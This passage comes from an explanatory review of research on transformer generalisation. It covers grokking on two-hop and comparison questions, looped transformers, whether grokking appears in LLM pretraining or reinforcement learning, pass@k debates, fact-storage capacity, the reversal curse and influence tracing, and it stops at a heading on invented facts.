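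To check this diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, presented as internal states instead of tokens. Accuracy improved substantially on the questions the model had been failing, although the extra training included no two-hop questions about those facts. The model already had the rule for combining the facts, so it had evidently lacked a usable copy of each one in the upper layers.

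### Questions that compare two people

Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer to compare 1,000 entities on 20 attributes. For example, it learned people's ages and had to say whether one person was younger than, older than, or the same age as another. The model again needed training far beyond the point where it fitted its examples. This time it also succeeded on the out-of-distribution test, which used facts that appeared in none of its training comparisons.

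Both kinds of question use the same number of facts, but comparing ages is easier because neither lookup depends on the other's result. The lower layers find both ages at the same time, each at the position where that person appears in the text, and the upper layers only compare them. One copy of each fact, in the lower layers, is enough, so the model can also compare ages it has learned only as separate facts.

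The researchers then built a much harder version. They left some people's ages out of the training data, but included comparisons between those people and others whose ages were known. A test question might be whether Ana is older than Dee when neither age is given. If Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal and Cal is older than Dee, the answer is yes, but working that out requires finding Ben and Cal among thousands of facts about other people.

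The small transformer answered 99.3% of these questions correctly. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Asking Gemini to write out its steps lowered its score to about 12%, mainly because it often concluded that the answer could not be determined.

This comparison is now mostly of historical interest. The losing models dated from 2024, before the first reasoning models, and had to use thousands of unfamiliar facts after reading them once, while the small transformer had trained on them at length. How the small model succeeded is more interesting. It had inferred most of the missing ages, although no training example required it to state them, so it could treat the test questions as ordinary comparisons. Enough comparisons with people of known age will determine an unknown age, and training had evidently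 compressed those comparisons into the age itself.

### Running the same layers twice

If the upper layers fail because they lack facts stored in the lower layers, sharing weights between the two should help. Wang and colleagues gave the first four layers the same weights as the last four. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution two-hop questions then rose, although much later than on the in-distribution ones.

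Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied this remedy more thoroughly in recurrent-depth transformers, which run the same stack of layers several times before answering. They used an invented world of the same size as Wang and colleagues'. Neither a four-layer stack that ran once nor an ordinary eight-layer model ever learned to answer the out-of-distribution questions. A stack that ran twice learned to answer them after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that ran four times needed about 2,000. The models first memorised, then answered new in-distribution questions, and began to succeed out of distribution only after mastering those.

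Running the stack more times also helped with longer chains of facts. In a smaller invented world, a model was trained on questions of up to 12 hops, with eight runs of its stack. When given extra runs afterwards, it could answer questions of up to 19 hops, but with too many runs its answers got worse again.

An earlier version of this experiment seemed to give much stronger evidence of reasoning, with models trained on up to 40 hops doing well at 80. Kohli and colleagues became suspicious and used patching to see which parts of a question affected the answer. They found that the models relied on the last few relations and ignored most of the chain. In that data, several entities could lead to the same one, so chains with different starting points tended to merge, and the final relations were nearly enough to determine the answer. They got the 19-hop result after rebuilding the data to remove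 this shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues also tried sharing layers, and extended the test to sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. The percentages of correct answers show how far this remedy goes:

| Design and training data | Both facts practised | First unpractised | Second unpractised | Both unpractised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
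| GPT-style, Wikidata sentences | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama-style, Wikidata sentences | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

An ordinary transformer scores close to zero in the last two columns on symbols, so this is a large improvement. But it is incomplete, because a model with one fully general procedure should do equally well in every column.

In a harder test, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, created two groups of 500 entities that shared relations but had no facts in common. The model learned the single facts about both groups but was trained on two-hop questions about only one. With two passes through its shared layers, it correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that group and 8.3% about the other.

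The bridge entity was almost perfectly readable after the first run in both groups. However, the internal state representing it only loosely resembled the one that the model starts from when the entity's name appears in the input. When Fu and colleagues blended the two states in roughly equal parts, accuracy approached 100% for both groups without any retraining. The model had therefore stored the facts and learned to look them up, but its first run produced Michelle in a form that its second run couldn't use properly. Shi found much the same in larger pretrained models by patching in the state for "Japan". Fu and colleagues' proposed design, DiscoLoop, builds the correction into every run.

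### Changing the data instead

An October 2026 experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can still learn to combine facts it has only seen singly. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept the standard design but changed how the training data presented each fact. Besides "Hay, born", the model also saw "placeholder, Hay, born", which puts Hay where the bridge entity would appear in a two-hop question. In a small world of 200 entities, accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions eventually reached 100%, compared with nearly zero with the usual training data.

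The new format worked only when the practised facts appeared in it along with the unpractised ones, perhaps because the practised facts connect the format to the two-hop questions. Using the format for only some of the unpractised facts gave partial success, and without any two-hop questions the model failed even in distribution. In a world of the original size, the model had improved only partly when training stopped. So the limits of the transformer's design can be overcome, but doing so took a format made for this one task.

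*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposed an earlier, even simpler method. It adds training examples in which an entity leads to itself, which encourages the model to represent Michelle similarly whether she is an answer or a starting point. This produced correct out-of-distribution answers on a simple task. According to Venuto and Venuto, the paper attributes those answers to a direct shortcut from the first entity to the answer. Venuto and Venuto tried a version of the method in their more complex world, without two-hop training questions, and it failed completely.

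Models trained on ordinary sentences have also needed practice at combining facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Models could recall about 97% of the single facts but almost none of the two-hop facts, such as a friend's birthday. The researchers tried nine ways of adding material to the training data. The best raised two-hop accuracy with the GPT-2 design to 76% for people who had appeared in combined facts, but every method left it at 1% or 2% for people who had not. The researchers suspect that the models had learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable rule.

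In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to produce grokking with real facts, using questions based on Wikipedia. Real data rarely contain enough combined facts. Theirs had only about one for every two single facts, so they had a language model write more. This raised the ratio of combined to single facts to 8 for comparison questions and 6.25 for two-hop ones. Some of the added facts were false, but the researchers report that even these could help, because they pushed the model to rely on relations instead of memorised answers.

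The accuracy of up to 95–100% reported in the paper's abstract applies to the comparison questions. These were mostly about whether two places are in the same country, and out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 59% to 96%. On two-hop questions, the model scored 93% in distribution but only 7% out of distribution, up from 3% without the extra data. Wang and colleagues found the same split with invented facts, so it isn't limited to artificial data. Using full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short statements slowed learning and limited the gains.

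### What a grokked model does with new facts

All of these tests use facts from the model's original training. A person who has learned how to find a spouse's year of birth can do it for a couple they heard about this morning. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a grokked model can do the same, and whether the long training needed for grokking achieves anything that better data would not.

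They used transformers with shared layers and the same kind of data as Wang and colleagues. They trained one model in the usual way, without any questions that required combining 2,000 of its facts. It fitted its training data by about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity became consistently readable in the middle layers on out-of-distribution questions, but the model needed about a million steps in all to use it reliably. A second model's training also included questions that paired each of the 2,000 facts with an ordinary one, with each of the 2,000 appearing both as the first fact and as the second. By 300,000 steps, whenever this model correctly combined two of those facts, the bridge entity was readable in its middle layers too.

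He and colleagues conclude that grokked and non-grokked models follow the same path. They think the model establishes a way of combining facts early on, then connects more facts to it during the long wait. This fits the finding that facts become usable in stages. Their evidence that the path is the same is weaker, because it comes from the logit lens, and Ye and colleagues showed that a model may not use an entity that is detectable with the lens. It is safer to conclude that enough varied practice brought the model to the same ability in less than a third of the steps.

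They also gave a third model practice with the 2,000 facts only as second hops. Its accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions rose long after it had fitted its training data, which looks exactly like grokking. But the bridge entity did not appear in its middle layers, so the model had found some other way to answer. A late jump in accuracy therefore does not prove that a model has learned to go through the middle step. This is a reason for caution about Venuto and Venuto's result, which rests on accuracy.

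Finally, He and colleagues taught the models 2,000 new facts about entities they already knew. They mixed in 8,000 old facts and two-hop questions about them so that the models would not forget them. When a new fact came first in a question, the models with the circuit could often find the bridge entity and complete the second hop right away. When a new fact came second, they still found the bridge entity but could not get from it to the answer. To do that, they needed another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts. The third model, which had only appeared to grok, memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

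He and colleagues tested only transformers with shared layers, a design meant to fix the problem with second hops. Sharing layers evidently helps when a model learns all its facts together over a long period, but much less when it learns new facts later. Balesni and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in Llama 3 8B, a far larger model without shared layers, which could sometimes get from a new fact to an old one but not from one new fact to another.

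## Does grokking happen when large language models are trained?

The transformers that grokked each learned one small task from examples repeated many times. Large language models learn from trillions of words on many subjects, and developers usually train them on most of that text only about once. Researchers have looked for grokking both in pretraining, the first stage of training, and in the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. They have found late or sudden improvements in both, but it is doubtful that these are grokking in the original sense.

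### Why pretraining might not produce grokking

Grokking requires a long period in which a network does well on its training examples and badly on similar new ones. Training repeatedly on the same examples makes this gap possible. The gap has little chance to develop in a model that reads each passage once, because every passage is new when the model reaches it. The training loss therefore measures how well the model handles unseen text.

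Pretraining also supplies far more data, and in the arithmetic experiments larger training sets shortened or removed the delay.

A huge collection of text may contain few examples of a particular skill, so a model could master everyday prose early and grok long division much later, and a loss averaged over all the text would hardly change. This is difficult to check because benchmarks don't resemble the training task. Researchers can test a modular-addition network on sums left out of its training data, but a language model learns to continue web pages and is then tested on exam questions, so there is no natural set of held-out examples to compare with the training set.

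### Ten snapshots of OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for such uneven delays in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose training text and intermediate versions are public. They studied ten versions, saved at equal intervals, on four subjects: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. For each subject, they measured each version's loss on 10,000 pieces of its training text and its score on a benchmark. The unfinished versions followed instructions poorly, so the researchers briefly fine-tuned each one before testing it.

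They counted a piece of text as memorised once its loss was low and had stopped changing. If ℓ(t) is the loss at step t and T is the end of training, this means

ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ 0.05

at that step and at every later one they checked. They chose the threshold ε separately for each subject, so that between 20% and 25% of the text qualified before the end. They counted a test question as learned from the step at which the model began to get it right reliably, with at most one later mistake.

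The model showed no sudden, general improvement during training. It memorised different texts at different times, and its benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after it had memorised enough of them. It had to memorise more text in mathematics and code than in the other two subjects before this happened.

The researchers then grouped the texts by the step at which the model memorised them and the test questions by the step at which it learned them, and matched groups of texts to groups of questions with similar content. In the four matched pairs they show from mathematics, the loss on the texts levelled off before accuracy on the questions jumped. The delay was longer for texts the model memorised later. They call this local grokking.

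### How much of the jump comes from the grouping?

Because the researchers grouped the questions by when the model learned them, each group must show a jump. Suppose a model learns 1,000 questions at a steady rate, 100 between each saved version and the next. Its overall accuracy rises in a straight line. One group is the 100 questions it learned between the fifth and sixth versions. The model got these wrong at the fifth version, since otherwise they would belong to an earlier group, and got nearly all of them right from the sixth onwards. A chart of that group alone jumps from 0% to about 100%, and so does a chart of any other group.

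The grouping doesn't guarantee a delay between memorising the texts and answering the matching questions correctly, but the choice of texts may explain part of it. Li and colleagues concentrated on texts that the model memorised early, which left many later training steps in which it could start answering the matching questions correctly. This doesn't explain longer delays for texts memorised later as easily, because they leave less time for a delay. However, the charts that show this pattern cover only four pairs in one subject. An obvious control would be to match the groups at random and see whether the pattern disappeared. The paper's additional checks vary the thresholds, the fine-tuning and the model, but they don't shuffle the groups or the pairs.

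"Memorised" also overstates how well the model had learned these texts. To test how much the threshold mattered, the researchers used average losses between 1.5 and 2.0. At a loss of 1.5, the model typically gives the true next token a probability of about 22%, and at 2.0 about 14%. By contrast, Power and colleagues' network got almost every training example right before it generalised. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach a low loss on text it has not yet read by combining what it learned elsewhere, and that earlier studies might have called this generalisation.

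Another problem is that OLMoE kept training on new text, whereas a network in the arithmetic experiments gets no new examples during the plateau. Any improvement in the arithmetic network must therefore come from a change in how it handles the old examples. OLMoE may instead have learned to answer the mathematics questions from text it was trained on after its loss on the matched texts had settled, which would be ordinary learning rather than grokking.

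### Changing routes through the network

The study has better evidence that OLMoE's processing kept changing after the loss settled. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers listed the experts used most in each layer for each text, and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's list into another's. This distance fell among texts on the same subject after the loss had settled, so the model was processing them in increasingly similar ways.

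Here the researchers did run useful controls. The distance between mathematics texts and code did not fall steadily, so the change was not a general drift across all text. It also wasn't simply the result of a change in how evenly the model spread its work among the experts. The researchers found the same pattern in a much smaller model, with 55 million parameters, that they trained themselves.

The evidence linking these routes to benchmark scores is weaker. Across the saved versions of OLMoE, accuracy had absolute correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with two measures: the distance between routes, and how smoothly the choice of experts changed from layer to layer. Training loss correlated much less with accuracy. But the researchers compared at most ten versions, all saved after accuracy had begun to rise. Any two quantities that each rise or fall steadily will be strongly correlated over so few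 points.

More similar routes might mean that the model had found general procedures, but the researchers didn't trace one, whereas Nanda and colleagues did for addition. Tracing one would have been worthwhile because He and colleagues found that a model trained on invented facts can improve late without forming the expected circuit.

### Familiar phrases first

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise the OLMoE study for having no held-out set and for measuring accuracy only after fine-tuning. They built a substitute for a held-out set from grammar questions. A model sees two sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", and passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. The researchers searched the training text for the phrase that determines which sentence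 is correct, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word, they put the question in the exposed group, and otherwise in the unexposed group.

They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps. In five kinds of grammar question, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on the exposed group than on the unexposed group. A sixth kind showed no delay. The researchers also split the questions at random into groups of the same sizes, 1,000 times for each kind of question and training run. These splits rarely produced delays as long. The OLMoE study has no comparable check on its grouping.

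The random splits don't rule out a simpler explanation. Phrases that appear word for word in the training text tend to consist of common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner whether or not it has memorised the phrases. A question also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, even if that was after the model had learned to answer it.

The delays are also far shorter than the one in Power and colleagues' main run. Muckatira and colleagues accept that they found a lag between two groups of questions rather than a similarly prolonged gap. Their experiment shows that small language models learn to handle familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, which we would expect with or without grokking.

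### Doubts about grokking in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that developers of large models needn't worry about grokking. Researchers have mostly produced it with small, artificial datasets. To produce it with other kinds of data, they have greatly enlarged the model's initial weights. When the paper was written, attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic conditions had failed. Jeffares and van der Schaar still think grokking can be worth studying for what it reveals about training in general, citing Prieto and colleagues, whose work on grokking exposed a rounding problem in a very common calculation.

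Barron and White (2025) report a negative result in *Too Big to Think* that is less damaging than it sounds. They trained transformers of four sizes on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, solved the missing problems, but the larger ones did not. Barron and White then trained the largest, with 10.6 million parameters, for 1.5 million steps to see whether it would eventually grok, but it still got all 40 attempts at the missing problems wrong.

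But this was a single run with 196 training examples and four test questions. Memorising so few examples is easy, so if Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory is right, weight decay may never have favoured a general rule. The result confirms that long training does not guarantee grokking, but such a small task is weak evidence about pretraining.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, concludes that researchers see grokking almost exclusively in narrow, closed tasks. It acknowledges "conceptually similar behaviour" in language models, but says that studies have not shown that the quantitative findings carry over to large-scale pretraining.

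Language models can learn general procedures in pretraining even without clear grokking. The review describes how models form induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, they predict C because it followed the first A B, whatever A, B and C are. In one group of models, these heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

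Researchers then changed the architecture so that even a one-layer model could form this circuit, and the model gained an ability that one-layer models otherwise never develop. This suggests that the circuit caused the improvement. Before the improvement, the models relied mainly on how common each token was. They acquired a general procedure suddenly, but without first memorising their training examples.

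### Sudden success in reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so a model should make no progress on problems far beyond its ability.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this problem by using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 online game. The player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Some parts of the factory remove a colour from the front of the tape and others add one to the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in the training data. In one type of puzzle, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green,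 green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

At first, the model made no progress when the researchers rewarded only complete solutions, so they gave partial credit based on the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. This soon stopped helping, with the model still solving fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

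The curve looks like grokking, and Sun and colleagues call it that, but this model was failing on its training puzzles during the plateau. A network that groks already gets its training examples right at that stage and fails only on new ones. This model had no memorised solutions to replace and was still searching for solutions that training could reinforce.

Such a search can produce a sudden jump even if the model improves at a constant rate. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the model finds a complete solution about once every 13 steps, and reinforcing it makes further successes more likely. If the success rate grows by 2% of its current value at each step, it takes about 230 steps to rise from 0.01% to 1%, which looks flat on a chart, and only about another 230 to reach 100%. Real training may not follow such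 a simple rule, but the jump alone doesn't show that the model had a sudden insight.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of when these plateaus occur. It analyses a simplified transformer on a task much like tracking swapped cups, with problems of different lengths. A model that starts from near-random choices can hardly learn long problems from rewards for final answers alone, but learning shorter problems makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is smooth if the lengths increase in small steps, but if there are large gaps between them, training stalls at each gap and then improves suddenly. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained a model to multiply numbers of different lengths.

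On this account, the plateau depends on how far the puzzles are beyond what the model can already do. The factory experiments fit this fairly well. Practice on related puzzles that also involved recognising patterns in the tape prepared the model for the hard ones, but practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the tape as a number did not. On one harder type of puzzle, the model never reached a complete solution, even with partial credit.

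What a model learns this way can carry over to some new problems. Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising separate skills, such as handling a rotating container or a moving one, it solved between 60% and 70% of problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before training. It scored close to zero on problems that required a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball keep repeating the same path.

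### Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning?

The factory puzzles were partly a response to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, who argue that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each one many attempts at every problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

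1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This score, called pass@k, can reverse the order of two models. Suppose the original model, known as the base model, solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Training then makes it perfect on one and hopeless on the other:

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
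| After training | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

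With so many attempts, a model might find the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition used in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the chains of thought behind rare successes. Among the hardest school problems that the base model could solve, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of thought. Among the hardest AIME problems, five of six did, excluding one unclear case.

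They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. For a solution of T tokens, they calculated the perplexity,

exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | problem, earlier tokens) ),

which is low when the model finds the text easy to predict. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity for the base model, so they resembled text that it would readily write itself. This part of the study covered only two problems. The researchers also found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, did outperform its base model even with many attempts.

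If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning made these models more reliable without teaching them new ways to reason. The models may still reason, because the base models had already learned to produce valid solutions, including some long ones in which the model reconsidered its work. This is evidence against the idea that next-token prediction can only produce a superficial imitation of reasoning, at least if the written steps contribute to the answers.

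The factory puzzles are still a serious counterexample to the general claim. If the base model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed all 12,800 times, and after training it solved nearly all of the puzzles. Its original success rate may have been tiny rather than zero, but a model that finds a solution once in 100,000 attempts can't solve the puzzles in any practical sense, and with enough attempts even random text would contain the answer. However, partial credit gave the model information that the usual pass-or-fail reward doesn't provide, so this experiment doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning would have succeeded.

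A later paper, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable. A model can therefore gain new abilities even when the total number of problems it can solve falls. When training used only problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, its score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks.

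*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses occur because training can suppress a correct answer that the model gives only occasionally, although it helps when the model's most common answer is correct. The length of training may matter too. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who argue that prolonged reinforcement learning keeps the trained model ahead of the base model. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result. Their main experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters.

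A February 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, suggests that both sides may be right about different problems. Training sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its ability. Evidence from inside the models is still limited. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training improved arithmetic by changing the final probabilities of the model's outputs, without changing how the model represents errors internally. This supports the sharpening view for arithmetic, which a base model can usually already do to some extent.

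For long problems, the difference between sharpening old skills and gaining new ones becomes less clear. Errors accumulate over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that greater reliability at familiar steps can let a model solve problems it previously couldn't. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will complete the solution about 60% of the time. A test with 1,000 attempts would probably appear to show a new ability, although the model had only become more reliable at steps it already knew.

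## Is a model's answer retrieved from memory or generated afresh?

A database and a language model can both name the first person to walk on the Moon. The database searches for a matching record and returns either that record or nothing. The language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, whatever the question, so it can always produce a next token. It writes "I don't know" only if training has made those words probable enough.

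Floridi and colleagues argue that asking a model about the Moon landing is not consulting a knowledge base, since the model outputs "Neil Armstrong" because those words most often complete such a sentence in its training text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, similarly contrasts predicting plausible text with retrieving verified facts. Nothing compares the model's answer with a record. But the model no longer has its training text when it answers, so whatever links the Moon landing to Armstrong must be in its weights, and using that link is a kind of retrieval. A model generates every answer token by token, but the share that is stored information ranges from most of the answer to almost none.

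### How weights hold facts

A memory much simpler than a transformer shows how weights can hold facts without keeping records. Represent each question by a list of numbers q and its answer by a list a, and store N facts in a single grid of numbers:

W = a₁q₁ᵀ + a₂q₂ᵀ + … + a_N q_Nᵀ.

Each term is itself a grid, which multiplies every number in the answer's list by every number in the question's list. To look up the first answer, multiply W by q₁:

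Wq₁ = a₁(q₁ · q₁) + a₂(q₂ · q₁) + … + a_N(q_N · q₁).

If every question's list has length 1 and is nearly perpendicular to the others, the first product in brackets is 1 and the rest are close to zero, so the result is a₁ plus a little noise.

This memory differs from a database in ways that matter for language models. Each fact is spread over the whole grid, so no single entry can be inspected or deleted. A question that matches nothing in the memory still produces a faint mixture of answers to other questions. The memory also works in only one direction, because multiplying W by a₁ does not give back q₁.

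Researchers measure a transformer's storage capacity in bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts the limit at about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could then store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The figure comes from models trained on invented biographies, with each fact appearing 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity was about half as large.

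In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could retain them only by memorising. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. They cite a model of that size whose training text took up about 7,000 gigabytes. Even with good compression, it could not store all of that text.

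Both estimates suggest that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They trained tiny one-layer transformers on random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest network that could learn them all. A network's width is the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. Across 11 sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

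They conclude that large models may hold much more than earlier estimates suggest. But the network's vocabulary table included a separate list of numbers for each entity in the experiment, and it grew with the number of facts. Random facts can't be compressed, so for large enough sets most of the information has to be in the table. The total number of parameters may still grow roughly in proportion to the information they hold.

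### Facts that a model has but fails to recall

The best-known failure of recall is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest model could name the person from the description in 96.7% of tests when the training sentences put the description first, but in none when they put the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

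Real facts showed a milder version of the problem. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for example Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parents it had named correctly, it could name their famous children only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each. Training to protect people's privacy may explain part of the gap, but older models without such training also showed a gap.

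GPT-4 could reverse a fact when the fact was in its prompt, so it did not lack the logic to do so. The simple memory described above fails in the same way. When a training sentence gives the director's name before the film, next-token prediction trains the network to produce the film after the name, but not the name after the film. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled data. Models failed because of the word order in their training data, not because they misunderstood inverse relations, and training on both orders largely removed the failure.

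Ordinary text often states a fact in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that most facts are rare, so the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens. They propose training on each text backwards as well as forwards while keeping names intact. Models trained with such remedies may simply store the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined networks whose training had fixed the failure and found little sign of a single representation that worked in both directions.

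The failure is smaller in more recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that came before it in the article. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Letting it think first narrowed the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Reversal did not lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

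The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Part of this gap comes from the definitions used. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model answered all four questions about it correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each test and question would appear to store 99% of facts and know only 66%. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but some of the gap would appear even if recall were no harder than storage.

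The comparison between rare and popular facts is more convincing because it applies the same standard to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read articles and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

Ordinary changes of wording made no significant difference to these models, but they can matter more for weaker ones. *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, by Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), used GPT-4o to rewrite the instructions before a set of trivia questions. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 29% with instructions that resembled its training text and 10% with instructions that did not.

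### Tracing answers to the training text

The same study's main aim was to find out how closely models follow the statistics of their training text. The researchers used Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters and public training data of about 207 billion tokens. They paired short phrases from questions with related phrases from the answers, and estimated from the training text

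P(answer phrase | question phrase) = (count of both phrases in the same document) / (count of the question phrase).

They then checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to answers that scored higher under this formula. On trivia questions, the rank correlation was above 0.35 by the strongest measure, and memorisation increased with model size. They found no significant correlation on translation or school mathematics. When translating, larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never appeared together in the training text.

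The trivia result is good evidence that factual answers depend on how often the relevant words occur together. The mathematics result is much weaker evidence of reasoning, because the Pythia models got fewer than 5% of those problems right. The study defines generalisation as departing from the training statistics, so nonsense also counts as generalisation.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing types of mathematics problem that their models could usually solve. They gave 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions to each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

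Measuring a document's influence exactly would require removing it, retraining the model and seeing how the probability of the answer changed. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated this effect mathematically for 5 million of the training documents. In a separate check on a smaller training set, removing the documents that the method ranked as influential lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

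For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Sometimes the document was in another language, such as Spanish. For the reasoning questions, the answer appeared there 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger. Many intermediate results occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had not been especially influential.

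Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included a formula or program for calculating a slope. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying learned procedures rather than retrieving answers.

The researchers' sample contained only about 2.5 billion tokens, so the models may also have relied on rare documents outside it. The researchers think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the documents they did find were relevant, which supports their view. But the finding doesn't refute every version of approximate retrieval. A model could retrieve a method, such as the slope formula, from its weights and then apply it to the new numbers, as a pupil does with a formula learned at school.

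### Why models invent facts

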